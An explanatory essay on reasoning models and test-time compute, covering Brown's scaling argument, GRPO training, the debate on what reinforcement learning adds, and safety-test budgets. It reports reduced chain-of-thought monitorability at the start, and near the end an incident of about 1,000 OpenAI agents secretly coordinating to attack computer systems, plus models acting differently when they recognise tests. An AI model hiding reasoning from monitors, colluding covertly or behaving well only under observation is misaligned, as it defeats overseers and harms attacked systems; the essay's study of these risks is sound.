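The warning came during an argument about OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra. Constantin (2026) reported in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that safety researchers thought the model did less of its reasoning in visible text. Jakub Pachocki, one of o1's research leaders and now OpenAI's chief scientist, addressed the problem that month in an essay, *An Alien Mind* (2026). The LessWrong post *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes him as writing that "our ability to rely on CoT [chain of thought] monitoring is progressively diminishing".

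Pachocki is also among the researchers behind OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, published in November 2026. They found that stronger pretraining improves what a model can do without writing its reasoning down, and that reinforcement learning can increase its control over what it writes. Both are imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor, but the researchers concluded that as models become more capable, they will become harder to monitor by reading their written reasoning.

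## Brown's explanation of o1 and the evidence since

Brown's launch-day thread briefly made the argument he has repeated since. He wrote that longer thinking "opens up a new dimension for scaling" because pretraining was no longer the bottleneck. He added that o1 thought for seconds, but OpenAI was aiming for versions that would think for hours, days or even weeks, a forecast quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum post *beware of the new scaling paradigm*.

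The argument was partly about money. Training costs had risen quickly, but Brown said in his 2026 Stanford lecture that an answer from ChatGPT without reasoning still cost less than a penny. If spending more per answer improved the answers, developers had a lot of room to spend more.

### Problems that reward longer thought

Brown told Sequoia Capital that someone who doesn't know the capital of Bhutan could think about it for two years without getting any closer. More time does help with a Sudoku puzzle, because a person can keep trying possibilities and will easily recognise the right solution.

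He called this difference a "generator–verifier gap". A problem has a large gap if a correct solution is hard to produce but easy to check. Brown placed all problems on a spectrum, with Sudoku near one end and the Bhutan question at the other, and used this spectrum to explain why o1 improved most in science, mathematics and programming. He said this was his own view of reasoning and acknowledged that other researchers define reasoning differently.

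Mathematics has an extreme version of the gap. Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check a proof line by line. Brown noted that a computer could in theory try every possible Lean proof until it found the right one. The checking would be reliable, but the search would take impractically long, so a good verifier is of little use without a generator that makes sensible guesses.

The gap doesn't explain every benefit of longer thinking for a language model. Adding up a long column of numbers is much easier on paper, even though checking the total takes about as much work as finding it. GPT-3's improvement on the potato problem was of this kind. The difficulty in the Bhutan example is also partly missing information, which a model with web access can look up.

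A model also has to check its own answers unless someone gives it a checker. Taking the most common answer from many samples is a simple but limited substitute. In his lecture, Brown cited Minerva, a Google model from 2022, whose score on the MATH benchmark rose from 33.6% to 50.3% with this kind of voting. The gains levelled off before 100 samples.

Brown told Sequoia Capital that o1's way of thinking for longer is general, unlike the search in game programs. o1 thinks in text, so it can use the same procedure on a proof, a program or a chemistry question.

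In 2025 he qualified this with his point about GPT-2, that a weak model has little to gain from thinking longer. He told Latent Space that a pigeon could think about chess for a thousand years and get no better at it. He admitted that he hadn't measured how sharply the benefit appears as models improve. Simple arithmetic suggests why it might appear fairly suddenly. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time and never catches its mistakes will complete a 50-step solution correctly about 0.5% of the time. At 99% per step, it will succeed about 60% of the time.

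### How such training can work

OpenAI did not disclose how it trained o1, so outsiders had to guess. *o1 a technical primer* explores four hypotheses. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published *DeepSeek-R1*, which describes a training method that produced behaviour similar to o1's. OpenAI may or may not have used the same method.

The cleanest experiment in that paper is R1-Zero. DeepSeek took a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters and trained it with reinforcement learning, without first showing it worked examples of good reasoning. In a short prompt, DeepSeek instructed the model to write its reasoning and then its answer. It used simple rules to reward correct final answers, code that passed tests, and use of the requested format. DeepSeek avoided using a neural network to judge the reasoning because the model might learn to exploit it.

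For each question, R1-Zero wrote 16 answers. The training algorithm, called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compared each answer with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Ignoring the reward for format, suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the other 12 earn 0. The mean is 4/16 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25/0.433 ≈ −0.58.

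The algorithm adjusts the model to make the tokens in correct answers more likely and those in wrong answers less likely, in proportion to each answer's advantage. It also limits how far one update can move the model. If only one answer in 16 is correct, its advantage rises to about +3.87, so a rare success gets a much stronger push than a common one.

GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, including those in useless digressions, without singling out the line that solved the problem. But over many thousands of questions, habits that tend to appear in correct answers become more common, and going back to fix an error is presumably one of them.

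The same formula shows why a weak model learns little. If all 16 answers are wrong, their scores all equal the mean, and the model learns nothing from the question. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem fails all 16 times in about 85% of groups, while a model with a 25% chance does so in about 1%.

### How much of the reasoning was new

During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% with one attempt per problem, according to the version of the paper that *Nature* published in September 2025 (the January version gave 71.0%). Voting across several attempts raised the final score to 86.7%. The answers grew much longer, and the model began to stop and reconsider its approach, although no one had given it examples of this. This behavior fits what Brown and Lightman said about backtracking in o1.

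DeepSeek also tried Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind AlphaGo, but couldn't make it work well at scale, partly because a language model has far more possible continuations than a Go player has legal moves. This is decent independent support for Brown's view that the search methods from games would not carry over to language models.

"Emergent" may still be too strong a word. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), Liu, Chen, Li and colleagues found that DeepSeek's base model wrote self-correcting remarks before any reinforcement learning. They also found that GRPO divides the penalty for a wrong answer by the answer's length, so a long wrong answer loses less per token than a short one. This flaw makes wrong answers longer and may explain some of the growth in the length of R1-Zero's answers.

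In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yue, Chen, Lu and colleagues compared models before and after this kind of training. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of a given number of attempts was correct. The trained models were clearly better with one attempt, but given tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and often overtook them. On one set of science and mathematics questions, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training mostly makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, and can narrow the range of problems it can solve.

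A base model can outperform its trained version when both get many attempts, even if it does worse with one. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 10% of the time, and training raises the first to 90% but lowers the second to zero. With one attempt at each, training raises the average success rate from 10% to 45%. With 50 attempts at each, the base model will almost certainly solve both problems, while the trained model can solve only the first.

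Other researchers have questioned both the measurement and the conclusion. Wen, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) argued in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that a base model given many attempts often reaches the right answer by bad reasoning, which is a concern on AIME because only the final number counts. When they also required correct reasoning, the trained models kept their lead. At Nvidia, Liu, Diao, Lu and colleagues trained a small model for longer and on more varied tasks. They reported in *ProRL* (2025) that it solved some puzzles its base model never solved in any number of attempts they tested.

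Chaubard put a similar objection to Brown in the interview that The Transcript Desk transcribed. Chaubard argued that a model that had only ever seen bubble sort, a slow way to put a list in order, would never arrive at merge sort, a much faster method, however long it thought. Brown agreed that it probably wouldn't, and said this was why pretraining needs diverse data. But if the model had any chance of writing merge sort, he said, it could recognise that merge sort was better because it sorted the list faster. Better training would then make such discoveries less rare.

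Brown's answer makes the dispute partly one of degree. Yue and colleagues seem right about the experiments they ran, and their finding is a good reason not to describe RL as creating reasoning from nothing. It matters less for RL's usefulness, because raising the chance of a correct answer from one in a thousand to one in four is an enormous improvement for a user who can't tell which of a thousand answers is right. Most of these experiments also used much smaller models and training runs than OpenAI's, so they don't show what OpenAI's later training added.

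### The released model and the trend

Brown told Sequoia Capital that OpenAI had been trying to explain that the o1 launch was "not really about the model that we're releasing", but about where it was heading. The claim was convenient for OpenAI because o1 had obvious weaknesses, but early outside tests supported both parts of it.

ARC Prize runs ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver must work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. In September 2024, o1-preview scored 21% on the public evaluation set, compared with 9% for GPT-4o. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet also scored 21%, though it did not do the kind of reasoning o1-preview did. o1-preview took 70 hours to finish the 400 tasks, while the other two took about 30 minutes.

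Terence Tao tried o1 on research mathematics that month. It identified a known theorem that could answer a vaguely worded question, which earlier models had failed to do. On a harder problem it could reach a solution with a lot of hints, but it did not come up with the key ideas itself. Tao compared using it to advising a "mediocre, but not completely incompetent" graduate student, and thought one or two further rounds of improvement might bring it to the level of a competent one. Lightman was more enthusiastic. He told Sequoia Capital's hosts that a former professor of his had given o1 a proof that no AI model had managed before, and it had succeeded.

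AI models soon solved most of the ARC puzzles. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 88%, compared with 75% for an average online worker, at a cost of about $3,000 per task, according to *Scaling inference*. This was an unreleased version of o3 that had trained on some of the public puzzles, and the version OpenAI released the following April scored only 53% at its medium setting. But a year after the first result, ARC Prize reported that GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% at under $12 per task. By then, ARC Prize estimated that the original o3 run had cost about $4,500 per task, almost 400 times as much.

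These results support Brown's emphasis on the trend. They also show that the models improved in ways other than thinking longer, since one did slightly better at a four-hundredth of the cost. Brown told Latent Space in 2025 that people underappreciated how much more efficiently the models were using their thinking.

### Tasks without a checkable answer

A reasoning model that learns from answers a rule can grade may improve only at tasks with such answers. Brown told Latent Space he was surprised that even established AI researchers often raised this concern with him. He cited deep research, an OpenAI product that searches the web for several minutes and writes a report, as an "existence proof" to the contrary. He said the product was popular and did the job well, even though no simple test can decide which report is best.

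A host asked whether a report could look good while its information was so-so. Brown thought people could tell the difference. That seems optimistic, because readers often ask for reports on subjects they don't know, and would have to check the sources to find the errors.

The deep research example disproves the strongest version of the objection, that these models can do nothing useful outside mathematics and code. It is weaker evidence that skill at mathematics spreads to other work by itself, because OpenAI trained deep research specifically on browsing tasks. Some of those tasks had known answers, and for the more open-ended ones a model graded the reports against a written list of criteria. Brown makes the fairly modest claim that models will improve wherever there is some measure of success, even a subjective one, which means someone still has to supply the measure.

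The 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad was a better test in one respect, because its proofs can run to pages and take an expert a long time to grade, whereas an AIME answer is a single number. An experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems, enough for a gold medal. Brown wrote at the time that the model was general-purpose and that new techniques, which OpenAI didn't describe, had made it much better at tasks that are hard to verify.

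Long creative work is a harder case. Brown told Chaubard that in 2017 he had been more than 90% confident that no AI would write a thought-provoking novel within ten years. With about a year and a half left, he thought his prediction was "not looking great". He suspected that existing models could already write one with an elaborate enough system of prompts, but he wanted to see it done with much less help.

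### From seconds to days

In his Stanford lecture, Brown described the progress since o1 by how long each system operated: seconds for o1, minutes for o3, hours for the olympiad model and, by 2026, days or weeks for "scaffolds". A scaffold is software that splits up a task, calls a model repeatedly and keeps track of the work.

The sequence simplifies the history a little. Lightman had told Sequoia Capital in 2024 that o1 was already thinking for a few minutes at a time. In the last step, Brown also switches from measuring a single model's chain of thought to measuring a system built around the model. He had told Latent Space in 2025 that scaffolds were a crutch and that better models would make many of them unnecessary. Still, the forecast has held up well. Two years after the launch, AI systems were doing useful work for days, which most people who tried o1-preview would not have expected.

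Even after the olympiad result, a large gap remained between competition problems and real research breakthroughs, according to the summary of *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, a Sequoia Capital podcast with Brown and colleagues.

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. The equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem is whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down. The proof shows that it can, by developing a singularity in finite time. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reported that 10,000 AI agents directed by OpenAI mathematicians had found the singularity. OpenAI said the effort began on 1 September, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

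The 130 billion tokens average 13 million per agent, or about 41 per second if every agent ran for the full 88 hours. One agent writing at that speed would need about a hundred years to produce as much text.

The two limits on longer thinking that Brown discusses most often are cost and waiting time. He told Latent Space that a model that thinks for three weeks takes at least three weeks to test, and researchers often need the result of one experiment before they can design the next. He considered this the strongest argument that AI progress could take a long time, especially in fields such as drug discovery, where the experiments themselves are slow.

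Using many agents in parallel reduces the wait, but Brown told Patel that it is less efficient because no single agent has the whole context. On some benchmarks, four agents finish in half the time of one, so they do twice as much work in total. The benefit also depends on the task. Brown said mathematics divides up fairly well and web research even better, but he doubted that 10,000 agents would help much with a novel.

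Brown credited the solution mainly to the underlying model, and in 林's Chinese translation of the interview he would not give the multi-agent method even 10% of the credit. This is his judgement, since OpenAI had not tried the problem with a single agent, and he said that careful comparisons at this scale would be too expensive. The figure refers to the way the agents worked together, not to test-time compute as a whole. He counted the ability to run the model for a long time, and in parallel, among the reasons for success.

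Axios reported that the announcement also led to a dispute over unpublished research by outside mathematicians. If the agents relied on other people's ideas, the result would be weaker evidence of what long thinking can achieve alone.

Brown had been too cautious about the date. He told Patel that the difficulty of the mathematics AI could do, measured by how long a human expert would need, had been growing about tenfold a year. In 许's account, an expert would need about 5 seconds for a grade-school problem, a minute for one from the MATH benchmark, 10 minutes for one from AIME and 100 minutes for one from the olympiad. From this trend, Brown had expected AI to solve a Millennium Prize problem in about 2028.

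### Safety tests and their budgets

If a model's ability depends on how much someone spends on each answer, a single test score is incomplete. Brown told Chaubard that scores should be plotted against compute or cost, and he credited ARC Prize with doing this early.

The point matters most for dangerous abilities. Developers test whether a model could contribute to catastrophic harm, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon, and use the results to decide whether to release it. In his Stanford lecture, Brown said that these evaluations typically cost less than $100, while a determined state could easily spend $10 million. A model that appears safe in such a test could behave differently with a budget more than 100,000 times larger.

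Brown proposes measuring performance at several budgets and extrapolating to larger ones. This would be better than a single cheap test, but a developer with results at $1, $10 and $100 would have to extend the line over five more tenfold increases, while OpenAI's published line for o1 covered only two. The projection could also miss an ability that appears only after a model has worked for a long time. Brown acknowledged that the only sure way to know what a model will do after a month is to run it for a month.

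In the lecture, he also returned to an idea from his 2023 thread, that people can pay for an early look at future abilities. He said an ability that costs $1 million to use today might cost $100 next year. The fall in the cost of solving ARC puzzles suggests the time to prepare may be short.

Some weaknesses in the tests would remain even with a larger budget. Brown and Patel discussed the Hugging Face incident, in which about 1,000 OpenAI agents secretly coordinated to attack computer systems. In 林's translation, Brown says that most measures of the model's alignment had looked good beforehand, but that a few had shown warning signs, which the team underestimated. Models are also getting better at recognising when they are being tested, so a model that behaves well during an evaluation may act differently outside it.

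Frequent releases make thorough testing even harder. According to 许, Brown said that OpenAI and its rivals were releasing new frontier models about every two months, while the tasks those models could handle might soon take three months. A lab on that schedule would have to release each model before it could finish testing the model on its longest tasks.
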